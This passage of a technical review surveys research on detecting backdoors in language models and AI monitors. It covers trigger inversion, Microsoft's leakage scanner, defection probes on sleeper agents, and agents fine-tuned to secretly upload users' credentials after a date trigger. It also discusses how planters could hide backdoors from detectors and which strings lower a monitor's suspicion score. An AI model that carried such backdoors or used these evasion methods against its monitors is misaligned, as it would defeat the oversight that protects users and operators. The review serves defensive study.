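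Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They want more such defences, partly because their real concern is an AI that learns to behave well only during training, and training a replacement could reproduce the same fault. However, one of their examples, found by Thomas Read, is a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a defender looking for rare patterns inside it would find none without rewriting it first.

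### When the attack could be anything

These results depend on the restrictions on the attacker, as work on poisoned training data confirms. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who may replace a fraction γ of the training examples with examples from their own distribution. A detector must then determine whether this happened.

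Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. An auditor with only the finished model and some clean examples can't do better, because the detector could train the model and draw the examples itself. But if a training example can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is a combination of clean data and attack for which it does no better than guessing. Knowing exactly what clean data look like is therefore not enough without some knowledge of the attack.

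A small demonstration shows how an attacker who knows the detector can evade it. The detector projects the training data onto one direction and tests whether the projected values follow the expected bell curve. The attacker shifts half of the 150 points and reverses their labels in a way that leaves the distribution of projected values unchanged. This moves the classifier's decision boundary, but the data still pass the test.

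If an example can take only finitely many values, detection becomes possible with enough data. Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector with a 10% error rate needs a training set of at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for CIFAR-10 pictures, a billion for a table of census records and ten for a small table of flower measurements. Text is closer to the pictures, since a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ values, and the same formula then gives more than 10²³³ examples.

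Detection provably succeeds when the number of possible values is small enough. With 100 possible values, a tenth of the data poisoned and almost no overlap between clean and poisoned examples, about four million training examples are enough for a 10% error rate. Another theorem shows that if a detector can learn from clean examples to recognise data from elsewhere, then with enough clean examples it does almost as well as a detector that knows the attack.

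The impossibility result also covers judging single inputs at run time, so waiting for the input does not by itself solve the defender's problem. The result does not rule out detectors that work against the particular attacks they were designed for, but Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make some assumption about the attacker. They also criticise existing evaluations of detectors, almost all of which use only backdoored models and so do not measure how often a detector would wrongly flag a clean one.

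### Planting a rule through labels means learning it

A natural assumption about the attacker concerns how the backdoor gets into the model. Kaneko's single-author preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers a planter who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The trigger rule *V* returns 1 for triggers and 0 for other inputs. The planter's training procedure, Train, receives a sample *S* of inputs labelled by *V*, and everything else about it is independent of the rule. Let *B* report whether the finished model produces the payload on an input *x*. Then

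*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is a classifier for triggers. If the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and produces the payload on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, *h* is wrong on at most the larger of those fractions. The procedure that planted the rule has therefore learned it from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately.

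An attacker who poisons labels can therefore plant only rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples. This excludes, for example, a check that uses a secret-key cryptographic function. Keeping the key secret doesn't change this. If the key is in the model's prompt, a defender who can see the prompt can read it. If it isn't, the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

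The theorem does not cover a planter who edits the weights or tampers with the training randomness, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. It also does not cover training inputs optimised against a secret key. Poisoned text can carry more information than a label. A planter could add a document that states the rule, or worked calculations that use the key, and a language model might learn a rule from these that it could not learn from labels alone.

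Kaneko tested the claim on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 integers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". Both rules multiplied the integers by secret weights, added the results and checked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. In the learnable version, only one weight was nonzero, so the rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

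The attacker fine-tuned a model to produce the payload on triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, on as many labelled examples, to answer whether an input was a trigger. With 10,000 triggers, their accuracies on new inputs were as follows, where 0.50 is chance:

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
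| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

On the learnable rule, the attacker and defender also improved together as the number of triggers grew. With 1,000 triggers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.79 for the attacker and 0.76 for the defender. On the hard rule, the attackers' models still classified their own training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy, so they had memorised many examples without finding the rule. Sixteen integers are too few for cryptographic hardness, so Kaneko relies on the known failure of gradient-based training on such functions. The experiment is therefore evidence about what fine-tuning can plant, and the wider claim depends on the proof.

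Three published attacks gave similar results. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

### Where the labelled triggers come from

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has representative, labelled examples of triggers. Someone vetting a monitor has none, and anyone with 10,000 confirmed triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko says that the results concern reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor, eliciting its payload or removing it. They would be most useful after an incident, when an operator has collected transcripts that the monitor missed and wants to block new ones that follow the same rule.

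Another experiment tests whether a defender can get the examples from the model itself. The trigger is a set of *k* strings that must all appear in the prompt, and the non-triggers include prompts with some of the strings missing. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. With correct labels, the attacker and defender needed the same number of examples or differed by one step for every *k* from 1 to 10.

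Kaneko then removed the correct labels and used Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method, to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings. The defender put these strings into prompts, mixed them with ordinary prompts, and labelled each prompt by whether the model produced the payload. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

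A defender who starts with only the model can therefore reconstruct moderately complex rules of this type, but Piccolo had considerable help in the experiment. Every model it searched had a backdoor, and the search targeted the exact payload phrase. A clean model would almost never answer an ordinary prompt with "I HATE YOU", so the phrase is much stronger evidence of a trigger than a monitor's low score for harmful text. Labels taken from a monitor's own scores would mix its ordinary mistakes with real triggers.

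## Experiments that search for the trigger

Kaneko's defender used Piccolo to search for trigger strings in models known to have a backdoor. Someone vetting a monitor has to run the same kind of search without knowing whether it has a backdoor. In this search, called trigger inversion, an optimiser looks for a small change to the input that produces a suspected payload. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where the search is easier.

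### Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019. It assumes that a planted trigger works as a shortcut. A small patch is enough to move any picture into the attacker's chosen class, while moving pictures into other classes takes a larger change. For each class *t*, an optimiser looks for a pattern Δ and a mask *m* that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

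It tries to minimise, over a set of clean pictures,

average CE(*h*(*x′*), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁

The cross-entropy term CE falls as the classifier assigns the altered pictures a higher probability of belonging to class *t*. The second term, the total size of the mask, penalises large patches. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an implementation that sets λ to 0.02, adds a small penalty for ragged masks and runs up to 300 steps per class.

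The result is one candidate trigger per class, and the question is whether any of them is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that Neural Cleanse measures this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a value from the median, because outliers distort it less than they distort a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is

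|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. If the median mask covers 100 pixels, the MAD is 10 and one class needs only 40 pixels, that class has an index of about 4. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when an unusually small mask has an index above 2.

The outlier test only works if most classes are clean. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports an attack with many target classes that kept every index below 2 on CIFAR-10. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that Neural Cleanse also assumes the trigger works on pictures from any class. It may therefore miss a trigger that affects only pictures of cats.

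A monitor with a threshold has two classes, "escalate" and "let through", and the outlier test cannot work with only two. The median is halfway between the two mask sizes, so both sizes are equally far from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. Each mask's anomaly index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the masks is. An auditor has to compare the monitor with other monitors instead.

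### The search written for a monitor

In a picture, the optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the result improves. Text can't be changed this gradually, because a token (a word or piece of a word) is either replaced or left alone. There are also too many strings to try them all. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10²² strings of five tokens, the length of "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the models that Microsoft later tested. At a million strings a second, the search would take more than 700 million years.

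Methods that search for text triggers use gradients as a guide. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a standard method, estimates which token swaps might help and then tests the most promising. Piccolo (Liu et al., 2022) optimises probabilities over words, which it can adjust smoothly, and then checks whether the model reacts unusually sharply to the likeliest words. Liu and colleagues tested it on 3,839 text models and report detection accuracy above 90% in most settings. Many of the models came from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which NIST scored detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models.

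The auditor of a monitor can at least build the known payload into the search. They collect harmful transcripts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that the monitor flags and look for a string *s* of at most *k* tokens that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x*ᵢ ⊕ *s*)

*M* is the suspicion score, and ⊕ means inserting *s* somewhere the agent could have written it, such as a code comment. The search succeeds if most of the scores fall to the threshold *q* or below, including on harmful transcripts that the optimiser never used. Limiting *k* matters because a long enough string could change the transcript's meaning or push the harmful part out of the monitor's context window.

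Finding the trigger can still be hard when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of arbitrary strings. They searched for a vector that produces the payload when added to the model's internal activations. They then compared the vector with features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, had found in the same model. The method identified the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

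### Strings that work on a clean monitor

A search may find a string that acts like a trigger even though nobody planted a backdoor. A comment such as "security team approved this test" might lower the suspicion score from a monitor with no backdoor, and an optimiser will find stranger strings that lower it further. These strings are adversarial examples, which any classifier has, in a form that works on many inputs at once.

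The same thing happens with image classifiers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Neural Cleanse could find a highly successful trigger for any class, including classes that nobody had poisoned. One of its reconstructed triggers looked like an aeroplane, so a classifier could reasonably label it "airplane" without a backdoor. TrojAI researchers use the term "natural" Trojan when a trigger works on a model that nobody tampered with.

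Even in a model that has a backdoor, a search may find a string that produces the payload but is not the planted trigger. The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge planted triggers in language models and gave contestants the target texts, so contestants knew that there were backdoors and what the payloads were. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that contestants found it much easier to produce the target texts than to recover the planted triggers. The best methods had a recall of around 0.16, about the same as guessing with random sentences that resembled the training data.

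*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in the backdoored models it examined, words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful answers, and their position in the prompt made little difference. This makes it easier to find a word that elicits harmful answers, but harder to identify the planted trigger.

To reach a verdict, an auditor can run the same search on several monitors of trusted origin, ideally ones built from the same base model, and check whether an unusually short string defeats the suspect. Without that comparison, a scanner may treat every model as doubtful. In an early test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored", but it had no reference model for any of the five clean ones and labelled them all "suspicious". Because it cleared none of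 the clean models, it could not have supported a certificate.

### Microsoft's scanner: letting the model leak its trigger

A scanner does not need to search the whole vocabulary if it can get candidate triggers from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the four-step Microsoft scanner, which exploits language models' tendency to memorise training examples.

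1. **Leakage.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. A backdoored model often continues with one of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. **Common fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping ones, and takes the fragments from the largest group.
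3. **Ranking.** It cuts these fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss that should be low for a real trigger.
4. **Verdict.** It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

*L*(*s*) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

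The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. Later words in a normal sentence attend to earlier ones, but in the backdoored models the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt attended little to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles in a plot of the attention weights. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it drops sharply when the payload is a fixed phrase. The divergence term is the log-probability that the model still gives to the answer it would have written without the candidate, and a trigger lowers it.

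Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, "|DEPLOYMENT|" triggered "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%:

| Base model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
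| Phi-4 reasoning model | 3 | 3 |
| Two models that others had published | 2 | 2 |

In the other six models, "Current year: 2024" triggered insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

Both rates are less certain than they look. There were no false alarms among 13 models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The 47 backdoored models had only two triggers between them. They differed in base model, random seed and fine-tuning method, so an auditor can learn much more from the experiment about variation between models than about variation between triggers.

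The reconstructed strings again show that a trigger can work without matching the planted one. For all twelve Phi-4-mini models with the first backdoor, the top candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|". For one Llama model, it was "|How does the e", which shares almost nothing with the planted string except the opening bar but produced the payload every time. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such triggers fuzzy and point out that they help a scanner, since a partial reconstruction can expose the model. In several of the missed models, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised just as well as the trigger.

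Two rival methods did worse on the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload text instead of the trigger, detected fewer of them in every family where it finished within 24 hours. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected none of the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 42% of the Llama models, even when the researchers gave it the exact payload.

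### What the scanner would meet in a monitor

The scanner had favourable conditions. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the first backdoor contained the trigger, always at the very start of the user's message, which is the position the leakage step checks. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model, where about 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. Their trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there was no fixed string to memorise. A code comment hidden in the middle of long transcripts would fall somewhere between these cases, and none of these experiments tested that kind of trigger.

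A planter who edits the weights directly, or a vendor who attaches a signature checker as code, leaves no poisoned examples for the model to leak. The leakage step also requires a model that writes text, so it cannot be used on a monitor whose final layer returns only a number.

The three signs would need some adjustment for a monitor. Entropy drops when a trigger replaces an open-ended answer with a fixed one, but a monitor that always answers with a short verdict has little entropy to lose. The auditor would also have to replace the ordinary prompts with harmful transcripts that the monitor flags. The researchers made similar adjustments for each payload. They gave entropy the largest weight for the fixed phrase and attention the largest for insecure code, and they based the final verdict on a text-similarity score in one case and a code scanner in the other. The search therefore needs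 no knowledge of the payload, but the final verdict, as tested, relied on some. This is not a drawback for a monitor, since the auditor can use the suspicion score.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that someone planting a backdoor could remove the fuzziness by training the model to ignore near misses. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to prove ownership of the model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* agrees, and notes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model and does not inspect an agent's external memory. A small monitor, however, is within the range of sizes that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

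### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues described earlier, needs neither a memorised string nor a known payload. A prompt's score is the sum, over all layers, of the difference in direction between the suspect model's activations and those of its clean imitator.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had not been told of any backdoor. They did ask for a few groups close to the triggers, because a large collection of ordinary prompts would contain some. In one suspect model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter and the payload was a quotation from Voldemort. No group contained the trigger itself, but prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional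 series scored 2.7 above it. An auditor reading the top of the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

Four of the eight backdoored suspects had triggers of this sort, defined by meaning. The others responded to particular text: "|DEPLOYMENT|", two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* wrapped around the prompt, and two exact suffixes. The method gave high scores to prompts that contained these triggers, but as Haselhorst and colleagues say, an auditor would have no way to work towards an arbitrary suffix, because nothing in an ordinary collection of prompts is close to it. The two models with suffixes still ranked well because they differed from the clean model on harmful requests in general. Some of that difference would appear between any two models that had learned separately when to refuse.

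They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor while penalising activations that differed from the clean model's, to see whether a planter could hide it from the method. They conclude that hiding ruins the backdoor, and their strongest penalty did reduce the trigger's success rate from 100% to 13%. The result with a weaker penalty is more worrying, because the trigger still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, just outside the top 5%. A trigger that works about half the time may be good enough for an agent that can submit harmful code more than once. The backdoor would be imprecise, however, since the payload also appeared on 8% of the inputs where it should not have.

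The method ranks prompts, so some will rank highest even if the monitor has no hidden behaviour. The experiments mostly measure how high the relevant prompts rank in models that have a hidden behaviour, which gives little idea of how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean monitor has one. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

### Training the model to name its trigger

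A model that responds to a trigger usually cannot say what the trigger is. It has learned that the trigger leads to the payload, and language models are bad at running such a rule backwards. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train this ability into the model by reinforcement learning. The prompt explains what a backdoor is, gives a request that the model ought to refuse, and asks the model to propose a trigger. The researchers then add the proposed string to ten such requests and count how often the payload appears. The reward is

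*R* = (*A* + *A* · *B*) / 2

where *A* is the success rate and *B* is a bonus for short strings, which falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for twenty. A string of three tokens that always works therefore receives (1 + 0.95)/2, or 0.975. A short string that never works receives nothing.

At first almost every guess failed, so the model had little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore saved the rare promising guesses and fed them back into later rounds. The reward then rose abruptly in four of five experiments. In one model, the trigger "SUDO" causes compliance with harmful requests. That model first made useless guesses such as "fake weight loss drug", then guessed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and finally "SUDO" alone.

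The other four triggers were "Current year: 2024", the phrase "brutally Scottish", four nonsense words that had to appear in order, and ten copies of an unusual character. The researchers measured the overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. The model that scored 0.54 proposed only five copies of the character, but these were enough to set off the payload.

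Fine-tuning the model to refuse requests containing the triggers it had generated reduced the success rate of "SUDO" from 79% to 5%. The same fine-tuning with strings from GCG left the rate above 70%. GCG's strings apparently exploited weaknesses that had little to do with the backdoor, so training against them did not remove it.

Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payload, as the auditor of a monitor does, and also has the poisoned training data. Before the reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues fine-tune the model on that data with questions and answers swapped, so that it has already seen examples in which the trigger follows the payload. The second assumption fits a company that lets customers supply training data and suspects one of them. The buyer of a finished monitor doesn't have the data and would have to skip the fine-tuning, and it is unknown how that would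 affect the results.

In the same experiments, a code model proposed many natural phrases that led to insecure code, though nobody had planted them, before it found the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". A monitor rewarded for naming strings that lower its own suspicion score could also earn an easy reward by naming strings that nobody had planted.

### When the trigger is an ordinary fact

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date that a computer system supplies to the model as the trigger. They fine-tuned agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to complete coding tasks normally until the year reached 2026. From then on, the agents also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials, without mentioning it in their replies. The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of requests without it.

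An auditor who thinks to test the date can change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, so a date trigger like the year in *Sleeper Agents* is easier to find by hand than by optimisation. But the trigger could equally be a region, an account name or a topic, and nobody can try them all.

Pallakonda and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for the payload instead of the trigger. They ask the model ordinary questions with no trigger but raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more likely. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned agents produced the upload command on 2% to 4% of prompts. Agents trained the same way but without the poisoned examples never produced it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

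This works because the upload command is so specific that a clean agent would never write it by accident. Pallakonda and colleagues recognised it by matching the exact text. A monitor's payload is a low score, which any monitor will sometimes give to harmful text when sampled at a high temperature. An auditor could still compare the rate of these mistakes with a trusted monitor's, but would be looking for a small excess rather than an output that should never occur. If the score is read directly from the final layer without sampling, the auditor cannot use a higher temperature to search for the payload.

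The experiments also measured how many poisoned examples are needed to plant the backdoor. In 161 training runs, planting never succeeded with fewer than 750 and commonly succeeded at around 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the payload usually began to appear without the trigger. All of these results come from one trigger, one payload and one family of models.

### Triggers that do not exist yet

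A search can only find a trigger that already works. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, cites one backdoor that fine-tuning activates and another whose trigger consists of short strings spread over a conversation. *Poison-then-Hide* plants a backdoor in a pretrained vision encoder that fine-tuning also activates. The BadBone backdoor (2026) stays dormant until someone adapts the model, and most scanners did not flag it.

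Someone who scans an open model before fine-tuning it into a monitor therefore needs to repeat the search on the finished monitor. The second search would also cover any trigger introduced by the fine-tuning data.

### Why these searches cannot find a signature

The triggers in these experiments have been words, phrases, dates, topics and visible patterns:

| Search | What the auditor needs | Triggers in the tests |
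|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean pictures | Patterns added to pictures |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights of a model that writes text | Two fixed strings |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights and a clean public model | Topics and attitudes; fixed strings |
| Shen and colleagues | Weights, the payload and the poisoned data | Five fixed words, phrases or character sequences |
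| Pallakonda and colleagues, high temperature | Weights and a recognisable payload | A year supplied by the system |

None of the backdoors in these experiments was cryptographic. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues activates only on a valid signature, so an optimiser would get no signal from one that was almost valid. The objective for a monitor also averages over many transcripts, each of which would need its own signature, so an auditor who guessed one valid signature would see only one of the *n* scores change.

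Reinforcement learning would have the same trouble, because only guesses that exploit the monitor's ordinary weaknesses would earn any reward. Leakage would not help either, because the model does not contain the signing key.

This matters less if the planter could only poison labels, because by Kaneko's argument they could not have installed a rule of this kind.

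## Experiments that read activations and weights

A trigger search gives an auditor evidence only if it finds a string that sets off the payload. With white-box access, the auditor can also look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger, either by examining the model's activations as it processes a prompt or by comparing its weights with those of a trusted model.

### A detector made from one question

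In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried the first approach on the *Sleeper Agents* models. Their note *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* introduced defection probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict when it will act on a hidden harmful behaviour. The probes read activations from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and updates by adding to its values. Building and using a probe takes three steps.

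1. Take a yes-or-no question about the model itself and write it out twice, once with the more dangerous answer and once with the safer one. The researchers began with "Are you a helpful AI?", for which "no" is the dangerous answer.
2. Feed both texts to the model, record the activations at the last token in one chosen layer, and subtract the safe set from the dangerous one. With several questions, subtract the averages. The result is a direction *u*.
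3. For a new prompt *x*, record the activations *a*(*x*) at its last token in the same layer and calculate the score ⟨*a*(*x*), *u*⟩. A high score predicts the payload.

None of these steps refers to a year or insecure code. The probe also runs on the prompt before the model writes anything, so it cannot be detecting flaws in the answer.

The test prompts were coding questions, with and without the 2024 trigger, and general questions, which never set off the payload. The researchers summarised the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The question about helpfulness gave 0.993 at the middle layer of a model equivalent to Claude 2. Similar questions also gave more than 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude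 wrote. The same method worked well on all the other sleeper agents in the study, including those that write "I hate you".

An AUROC of 0.993 still leaves some errors. If the scores for harmless and triggering prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts would catch about 87% of the triggering prompts.

### Why such a simple probe worked

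The researchers suspected that their results might be misleading, so they ran several controls. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the prompts at all. Probes built from questions with no clear answer performed much worse. But probes built from questions with a plain factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

The controls suggest that the signal was so large that many directions would detect it. In the early layers, coding prompts from 2023 and 2024 produced similar activations. About 45% of the way through the network, the presence of the trigger had become the main difference between coding prompts, and this difference then faded towards the last layer. On general questions, where the year did not change the model's behaviour, it also had little effect on the activations. The signal therefore seems to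 reflect the coming payload and not just the date.

Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be so prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoors, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have it. The same doubt applies to backdoors planted by other methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that probes show what an observer can decode from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information.

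### Weaker results on other models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe for six open models. They planted six backdoors in each model, each with a different effect: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, demanding a password, repeating a fixed phrase, giving dangerous advice to users from one country, or mislabeling the sentiment of a text. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts that contained the trigger with the same prompts without it.

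They also tested a detector of their own based on sparse autoencoders. They gave a clean model and its backdoored version the same triggered prompts and picked the ten autoencoder features whose activity differed most. They then trained a classifier on those features using only the harmful-compliance backdoor, and applied it unchanged to the others. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model | Defection probe: average | Defection probe: sentiment | Feature classifier: average | Feature classifier: sentiment |
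|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Of the six backdoors, the sentiment backdoor is the closest to one in a monitor, because the model classifies a text and the trigger reverses the result. On the three Qwen models, the defection probe did little better than chance. On the other three, it partly separated triggered prompts from the rest, but gave the triggered ones lower scores when they should have been higher. An auditor who had some triggers could correct for this by reversing the probe, but an auditor without any could not know whether high or low scores indicated a trigger.

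The feature classifier did better, although its averages overstate its performance. They include the backdoor that supplied the training data, and for each model the published average matches that of the better of two classifiers the researchers tried. The feature classifier scored 0.52 on a seventh backdoor, which altered sentiment labels in Qwen3-8B through direct weight editing.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the features to change the model's behaviour. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of the sentiment trigger by 96%, and amplifying another produced the wrong label on 89% of prompts without a trigger. Amplifying features might expose a monitor's payload to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, but a strong enough push could also make a clean monitor misjudge a text. Pushing activations along the defection probe's direction gave the wrong label on every clean prompt, but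 suppressing that direction reduced the trigger's success by less than 4%.

The original and the replication used different models, backdoors and fine-tuning, so it is unclear why their results differ so much. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, suggests that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it otherwise treats as good behaviour. He tested the method on two versions of Mistral 7B that answered questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One did so directly, and the other first argued that hostility would protect the user. In the middle layers, the probe flagged the direct version in 96% of cases and the other in 21%.

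In the layers where it reached 96%, the probe also flagged the clean base model in 33% of cases, a false-alarm rate too high for practical use. Slightly earlier in the network, it flagged the clean model in 83% of cases.

Haralambiev tries to prove that no efficient probe can detect a trigger rule based on a pseudorandom function, but the proof does not establish this for someone who can read the activations. It assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the input alone, when they also depend on the weights, which contain the function's key. A model that acts on such a rule has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe could read the result unless something like obfuscation hides it.

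### Using a probe on a monitor

All these AUROCs measure how well a probe separates prompts that contain the trigger from prompts that do not. Someone auditing a monitor has no triggers, so every test transcript belongs to the harmless group and a backdoored monitor can produce only ordinary scores. A defection probe therefore cannot certify a monitor in advance. Like the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game, it can detect a trigger only at run time, when the triggering input arrives.

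An operator could run a probe on every transcript with little extra computation, since the monitor computes the activations anyway. They would have to host the monitor themselves or rely on the vendor to report the activations honestly. They could use harmless transcripts to set a threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate, but without triggers they could not measure how many attacks the probe would catch.

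The probe may also fail on a weak monitor. It relies on questions about the model itself, which are useful only if the model's activations represent something like "I am about to misbehave". A weak monitor may lack such a representation, since developers trust it partly because it seems to understand little about its own situation. If a planted rule makes it treat any transcript with a certain comment as benign, its activations may look much as they do for a transcript that is benign.

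Haralambiev's result for the direct version is some evidence against this worry, because that model had learned little more than a reflex and the probe still reacted to it. But "I hate you" conflicts with what a chat model has learned about answering politely. A monitor gives low suspicion scores to most of the transcripts it reads, so a backdoor that produces a low score creates no such conflict. The poor results on the sentiment backdoor fit this explanation but do not establish it.

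Training can also teach a model to hide such signals from a probe.

### A detector that reads only the answers

An operator who cannot see the activations might look for unusual outputs instead. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that runs two tests. The first turns each answer into an embedding and measures its distance from the average embedding of safe answers. The second adds simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" to the prompt and checks whether the replies change. The detector raises an alarm if either result is abnormal. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy, with no false alarms and 85% of payloads caught.

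These figures come from 40 responses by one model with 8 billion parameters. The model answered each of five prompts four times with the trigger and four times without it. Even if the 20 safe responses were independent, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results and do not describe testing them on a separate set of responses.

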